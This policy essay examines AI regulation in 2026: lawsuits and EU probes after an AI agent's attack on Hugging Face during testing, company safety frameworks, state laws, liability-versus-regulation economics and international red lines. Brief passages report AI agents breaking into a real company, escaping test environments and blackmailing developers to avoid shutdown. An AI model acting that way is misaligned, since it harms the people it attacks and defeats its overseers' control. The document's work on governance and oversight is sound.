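The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and officials had to decide to bring it. They now have to persuade a court that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. A judgment against OpenAI could still affect how other developers run their tests, because they would learn from it which safeguards a court considers adequate.

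The European Commission began by seeking information. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews account cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests to leading developers cover security (including whether models run in environments they can't escape from), external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

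Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act had already given the Commission the power to investigate model developers and fine them up to 3% of annual turnover, but no event triggers an investigation automatically.

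The case may fail because the Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world, but neither developer meant to test its agent there, and a court might hesitate to treat an accident as a real-world test.

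If the exemption applies, the developer of a model that causes harm before release might escape the Act's duties, while the developer of an equally harmful model already on sale would not. That would be a poor result for a law meant to address loss of control of AI, because the strongest models spend their first months inside the companies that make them.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

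Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold, although no break-in had occurred. METR's assessment, published five days earlier, had left it uncertain whether the pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic could still declare the threshold met because its policy also counts progress the company expects.

The policy then called for more security, logging, alignment assessments and risk reports, but did not require Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. Anthropic had written the trigger and the duties in advance, but its managers still had to judge whether the trigger applied and could decide whether to stop.

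A company can more easily admit crossing a threshold when the admission doesn't stop its work. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a halt. OpenAI first said that Astra might meet it, then confirmed that it did in the same publication that described the safeguards for release. OpenAI gathered more evidence in the weeks between, which could explain the change. But a severe consequence gives a company a reason to delay the finding that triggers it, which is an argument for having someone else make the finding.

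### Changes to the frameworks and doubts about halting

Both companies revised their frameworks as their models approached the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold back unilaterally, because less careful rivals might carry on. OpenAI had already written in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

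In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023. The company wanted a framework that covered training as well as deployment and better reflected the environments its models work in.

There are good reasons for such changes. OpenAI's existing framework focused mainly on deployment, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that testing could be dangerous too. OpenAI's new containment rules are stricter than the ones they replaced, but Anthropic's revision was less strict on the central question of whether it would stop if other developers did not. Both developers could change their promises just when keeping them would have become burdensome. A revision is easier to trust if the old rule stays in force until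 the new one is ready, and if the company publishes its reasons before it knows which version its next model would breach.

Observers disagreed about how much the August pause proved. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign and a possible guide for others. She thought developers needed "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they took it by choice or because they had to. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was for companies to verify alignment internally.

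Experts at The Future Society's session in December 2025 expected companies to resist binding limits by lobbying and by threatening to withdraw their services. They also expected companies and governments to invoke national security and competition with China. President Trump made a similar argument in September 2026. According to Condon, Trump told reporters after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping that the US would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China.

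Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, found more support for halts that outsiders control. They asked 76 experts about 27 measures, including an immediate halt to development or deployment when a model crosses thresholds set by a third party. Between 51% and 78% agreed that this measure would effectively reduce risk, depending on the type of risk, and 97% thought it technically feasible. The experts were asked to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, and only about 8% of them worked in industry. The results therefore support legally binding thresholds, but they are little evidence of whether a company would obey thresholds it set for itself.

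OpenAI has proposed a partial answer to the problem of one developer stopping alone. Under the proposal, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Shared rules would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, but OpenAI has not specified the level of the threshold or what would count as passing.

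### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act enforce published promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to follow their own published frameworks. It has been in effect since 1 January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it assesses its models against them and what safeguards it applies. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework or a materially false statement about complying with it. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

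SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding without requiring legislators to choose a threshold. If a developer promises in its framework not to deploy a certain kind of model without a particular safeguard, doing so is a violation. The framework must also cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. SB 53 may therefore be clearer than the AI Act about incidents such as the one at Hugging Face.

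The law can only enforce what the company has written. A developer that promises to "consider" a pause complies by considering one, so a cautious lawyer may advise promising less. Companies can also separate their legal commitments from their more ambitious ones. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise publishes a compliance framework for SB 53 separately from its scaling policy. California probably could not enforce OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level if that promise appears only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, though a false claim to have kept it might still be a violation.

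New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

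These sums are very small for the companies concerned. A model that earns $20 million a week would cover a $1 million fine in a little over eight hours, so a single fine would not deter its developer from breaking a promise to withhold it for a month, even if detection were certain. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules could worry customers and investors. But neither law automatically blocks a release or stops a training run when a safeguard is missing. Whether that happens still depends on what the developer has promised and whether a court would enforce the promise.

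## Which rule suits which harm

A $1 million fine may persuade a company to report an incident on time, but it won't stop someone who wants to start an epidemic. Long before AI, economists who study law asked when to punish harm afterwards and when to prevent it by setting conditions beforehand.

The economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling accidents. Under liability, whoever causes harm pays for it later, and the prospect of paying makes people careful. Under regulation, an authority tells people beforehand what precautions to take. Four factors decide which works better:

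1. Who knows the risk. If the people creating a risk understand it better than an authority does, liability lets them choose sensible precautions for themselves.
2. Whether the injurer can pay. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a harm larger than that.
3. Whether suits would succeed. Liability deters little if victims don't know who harmed them or can't prove it.
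4. Administrative cost. Courts deal only with harm that has happened, whereas inspectors have to deal with everyone who might cause it.

Use bans fall between liability and regulation. The state usually enforces them, and a company can breach some of them before anyone is harmed. But authorities mostly apply them after a violation, so, like liability, they work poorly against offenders who are hard to find or have no money. A breach-triggered redline that holds a system back until its developer meets a condition is regulation in Shavell's sense.

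The factors point in different directions for three of the harms discussed so far:

| | Social scoring | Help with biological weapons | Labour abuse in data work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | Legislators understand it well enough to forbid it | Developers know the model, and governments know more about weapons | Workers and their employer; the developer may never have asked |
| Can the injurer pay? | Usually | No | The developer can, but a subcontractor may not |
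| Would suits succeed? | Rarely, if the score is secret | Rarely, because the cause is hard to trace | Rarely, because workers are poor and the developer is abroad |
| Cost of checking beforehand | High, because any organisation could build a score | Fairly low, because there are few frontier developers | High, because there are many suppliers |

A use ban suits social scoring, backed by inspections because victims may not know about the score. Checking every database in advance would be expensive and find little.

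Biological weapons are the clearest case for acting beforehand. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose at most its $10 billion in assets, so its own expected loss is $100 million. Liability alone gives it no reason to spend more than $100 million to prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

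Labour abuse is a mixed case. A developer can usually afford to pay what its subcontractor owes, so joint liability would work if workers could sue. Since they often can't, a duty to keep and disclose records would help both them and any inspector.

### Rules written in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines a related choice. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides what the law required after someone has acted. Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

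A rule is worth writing when many people will use it. Suppose an exact definition of social scoring costs an extra €5 million to research and draft, but saves each organisation €10,000 in legal advice. It pays for itself once 500 organisations have used it, and far more than 500 banks, landlords and councils might want to score people.

For biological weapons, the rule would apply to only a handful of developers, and the right tests change with each generation of models. An exact rule might be obsolete before it had been used enough to justify the work of drafting it. A standard such as "adequate safeguards" would be easier to write, but a court might settle its meaning only after an attack. An official can avoid this by judging each model before release, using evidence from the developer. This takes a lot of work for each model but is manageable when there are few of them.

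Some of the drafting of rules for data work is already done, because the International Labour Organization has defined forced labour and many countries have minimum wages. Limits on exposure to violent material would need new research, which would probably be worth its cost because many thousands of people do data work.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law should be. A legislature could add detail to the AI Now Institute's one-line ban on emotion detection, for example, without leaving the details to the courts.

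### A comparison with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would bring benefits worth 100 units, with a 1% chance that somebody will misuse it to cause serious harm. A regulator could block the release, which removes the risk but gives up the benefits. Or it could allow the release and ban the misuse, which cuts the chance of harm to 0.1%.

| Size of the harm | Expected loss with no rule | Expected loss with a use ban | Loss from blocking |
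|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 100 |

The use ban is better at 50,000 and blocking is better at 500,000. They are equally good at 100,000, which is the benefits divided by the chance of misuse that remains under the ban: 100 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1). Changing one estimate at a time moves this break-even point:

| Change | Harm above which blocking is better |
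|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| The benefits are 200 | 200,000 |
| The chance of misuse is 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| The ban prevents 99% of misuse | 1,000,000 |
| The ban prevents 50% of misuse | 20,000 |
| The ban prevents 10% of misuse | about 11,000 |
| Blocking removes only 95% of the risk | 200,000 |

The benefits are the easiest of these to estimate, because a regulator can at least look at what people pay for similar models. Nobody has good data on how often people would use AI to attempt mass murder, and if two experts' guesses differ by a factor of ten, so will their break-even points.

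The effectiveness of the ban matters just as much and is easy to misjudge, because a rise from 90% to 99% looks small but cuts failures to a tenth. A ban might well stop 90% of employers from monitoring emotions, because they have reputations and assets to lose. People planning an epidemic already face the most severe legal penalties, so a further ban would deter very few of them. If it stopped 10%, blocking would be better for any harm above about 11,000.

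The last row covers attackers who can switch to a rival's model. If blocking prevents no more misuse than the ban does, the ban is better no matter how large the harm is.

The example also treats blocking as permanent. If the benefits would arrive evenly over ten years, a 90-day delay loses only about 2.5% of them. That is a small loss if somebody uses the 90 days to make the model safer.

The calculation is different for labour abuse because the harm has already happened when the developer applies to release the model. Blocking the release helps by deterring the next developer. But officials may be unwilling to withhold a model worth 100 over unpaid wages worth 0.1, and developers will discount a threat they don't expect officials to carry out. For most breaches, a fine and an order to pay the workers would be more believable.

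### California's SB 1047 and the case for regulating applications

California's legislature faced this choice in 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 1047, a breach-triggered redline built on a standard, "unreasonable risk". The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, and to be able to shut it down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage or mass casualties from a biological weapon.

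Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and one of the bill's best-known critics, argued that lawmakers should regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. He compared the technology to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The manufacturer can't know which, and it can't design a motor that works in a blender but not in a bomb.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for partly similar reasons. He objected that it ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's basic functions. He also warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Another computer scientist, Fei-Fei Li, feared that developers would stop publishing their models' weights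 if they were held responsible for what other people did with them, which would hurt universities and start-ups.

Ng's comparison works well for harms such as biased hiring, but less well for weapons. A bomb-maker who buys a motor still has to know how to build the bomb. A model that guides a novice through laboratory work may supply the only thing the novice lacks, which is know-how. Governments also regulate some general technologies before anyone knows how a particular customer will use them. In June 2026 Amodei proposed treating frontier models like cars, aircraft or drugs, with technical tests modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. An aviation regulator can check that an airliner's engines work without knowing where it will fly, but it chooses what to check using decades of accident records, which AI testers lack.

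Rules on applications also don't cover a model that isn't used in one. The main model behind the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, so only a rule addressed to the developer could have applied.

Newsom's point about size is partly right. Participants in The Future Society's session also noted that better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. But a legislature can lower the threshold or add a test for smaller models. Size only determines who has to test, and a large model that proves harmless can go on sale.

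Li's objection is the hardest to answer. Lawmakers had amended SB 1047 to limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but the ban on unreasonably risky releases still applied to open models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. Supporters of the bill have to accept that some models would be too dangerous to publish, even though researchers would lose access to them.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the published safety plan but dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These states regulate models, but mostly by requiring developers to disclose what they do. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier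 laws urged developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe. They would have had less reason to do so if their laws could hold back a dangerous model.

### Acting early and acting late

Critics of conditions on models worry about rigidity. Participants in The Future Society's session pointed out that AI systems already help to train other AI systems. Any limit on self-improvement will therefore cut a continuous process at a somewhat arbitrary place. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and people accept them because some number is better than none. How a legislature can change the limit matters more. A limit that expires after two years unless legislators renew it would keep up with the technology, but it would also give lobbyists a chance to weaken it at each renewal.

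Developers may also game a condition, for example by quietly changing a model after it has passed its test. The session's participants suggested cryptographic commitments as a remedy. Before release, the developer would publish a short code computed from the model's files and the developer's statements about the model's abilities. Anyone who later received the files could repeat the computation, and even a tiny alteration would produce a different code. This would reveal a substitution, but not whether the original statements were true.

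Compliance also burdens small firms more, because much of its cost is fixed. A $2 million testing programme would take 20% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 million a year, but 0.4% if it earns $500 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, as SB 53 does from its main duties, but they may then miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model. An exemption makes more sense for paperwork than for a ban on using AI to undress people in photographs, because an honest start-up can obey that ban at no cost.

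Restrictions on AI can also deprive people of its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for slower progress, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Use bans can have similar drawbacks. Some participants in The Future Society's session warned that broad limits on children's use of AI could restrict their freedom of expression and stop them learning to cope with the technology.

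The case for holding a model back, by contrast, rests on harms that nobody can reverse and penalties that come too late. A regulator that holds back a safe model can allow its release next month, but it can't recall published weights or undo an epidemic. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die while they wait for a treatment. But a six-month delay loses roughly six months of benefits, while the damage from a bad release has no such limit. The case for waiting is strongest if the regulator expects to learn something in the meantime. If six more months of testing would leave it just as uncertain, the delay only postpones the benefits.

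Late enforcement is much more tolerable when money can repair most of the damage. A court can award back pay with interest to an annotator whose employer withheld wages. It can do less for someone who lost a flat because of a secret score, and it can do nothing for someone who has died.

### Combining a use ban with conditions

Legislators can combine regulation with liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator doesn't know each firm's risks, so a uniform minimum requirement will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Liability encourages firms with unusually high risks to do more than the minimum, while the minimum constrains firms that expect never to pay damages. The regulator can therefore set the minimum lower than it would if nobody could sue.

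Suppose the regulator in the earlier example both bans the misuse and requires safeguards that cost 20 and stop 95% of the misuse that gets past the ban. The remaining chance of misuse would be 0.005%.

| Size of the harm | Use ban alone | Use ban and safeguards | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 20.5 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 22.5 | 100 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 45 | 100 |
| 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 270 | 100 |

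The ban alone is best for harms below about 21,000, the combination for harms from there up to 1.6 million, and blocking for harms above that. So a condition on release is most useful for harms in the middle range, if the safeguards work as well as the regulator believes. If they stopped only half of the remaining misuse, the combination would cost 270 at a harm of 500,000, and blocking would be better.

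### Amodei's legislative plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

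*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of Axios reporting, gives two of the details: developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases.

A developer meets the waiting condition by letting time pass, so nobody has to agree on a threshold for dangerous self-improvement. The difficulty is deciding what counts as using the new model to help build its successor. A researcher who asks it to correct a few lines of training code has arguably done so. Embedded evaluators could check the company's internal records for this, but an inspector who visited twice a year probably couldn't. The wait also gives testers time, but it doesn't require anyone to act on what they find, so the plan relies on the power to block for that.

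A mandatory test is much weaker if the tester cannot block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that centred on tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing. CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed the testing deadline. The framework would therefore have depended on CAISI having enough staff to finish the tests on time.

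Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and a team needs 20 working days to test each one. With two teams working 220 days a year, the centre can test 22 of the 30 models, and the other eight go on sale untested. If a missed deadline blocked release instead, the same shortage would delay eight models, most of them probably harmless. Blocking release is better where the possible harm is catastrophic, and it also gives developers a reason to support the centre's budget.

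An earlier proposal from Anthropic shows which companies such a law might cover. Quartz (2026) reported in June that it would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. It listed four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI-accelerated AI development. On Shavell's factors, liability works badly for these harms. Social scoring and the treatment of annotators are not on the list, so a country that adopted the proposal would still need use bans and labour law.

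### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has gained enough influence over regulation to make it serve its own interests. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want to secure their position and keep out competitors. Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but did not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic.

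The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal count against the simplest version of the regulatory capture charge, because the duties would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, while start-ups would be exempt. But large companies could still gain by pressing for tests that suit their existing methods, and a growing competitor would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious threat. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of capture before.

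Who writes the tests and who pays the testers are better guides to whether a rule would prevent harm than a company's motives. Participants in The Future Society's session discussed a scheme in which governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, licensed private organisations would certify that developers meet the requirement, and developers that failed could lose their operating licences. If each developer could choose and pay its own certifier, strict certifiers would lose business, a problem that private factory audits also have. A government could avoid this by assigning certifiers itself and paying them from a levy on all developers. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could also run the assessments itself, which the Institute for Security and Technology thought might be faster and more independent.

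### What states can agree on and verify

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December, and the year's other diplomacy had produced appeals, voluntary promises and plans to negotiate.

On 7 September, Volker Türk called on countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. Stanciuc reported that he described AI as "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. A treaty could not use that wording directly because it treats a behaviour as proof of excessive capability, when even a weak model might escape from a badly built test environment.

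Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

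Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a globally inclusive framework within a year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he also wanted international oversight to keep the technology under human control. Even if governments meet his timetable, they will finish almost a year after the Global Call's deadline.

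Talks on autonomous weapons are the furthest advanced. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

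Use bans may be the easiest rules to agree on in principle. Global Partners Digital sees broad agreement among governments, technologists and others on prohibiting social scoring, predictive policing, biometric mass surveillance and manipulative systems. The agreement is probably weaker than this suggests, since the EU's own bans allow police some use of predictive tools and live face recognition. These bans are also hard to verify between states, because a government can score its citizens on its own computers, and foreign inspectors would need access to its police databases to find out. Human control over weapons is hard to verify for a different reason. Participants in The Future Society's session observed that an inspector can confirm that an officer has to approve each strike, but not that the officer thinks about the decision.

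Capability limits are harder to agree on because the countries with the most capable models would give up the most. Participants in the session considered cooperation between the United States and China essential to any universal limit on loss of control. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that such cooperation is a long way off. The two governments have taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. Sharing reports does not require either side to stop anything or admit inspectors.

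If the major powers agreed on a capability limit, it might be easier to verify than a limit on uses, because training a frontier model takes large data centres that are hard to hide. Inspectors would still need to know what the computers were doing, and more efficient algorithms would gradually allow the same training at smaller sites.

For biological and chemical weapons, several participants in the session preferred to extend existing treaty prohibitions to AI through litigation and court rulings. That would avoid a new negotiation, but each prohibition would keep the strengths and weaknesses of its treaty. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no international inspectorate, so a ruling that it covers AI would not give anyone the right to examine a model.

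Most participants thought governments should work through existing coalitions and laws without waiting for a treaty. For example, one government could refuse to buy systems that lack certain safeguards, and others could copy a model law. National law can be especially useful for labour conditions, because a country can make them a requirement for access to its market, as the EU has done for goods made with forced labour.
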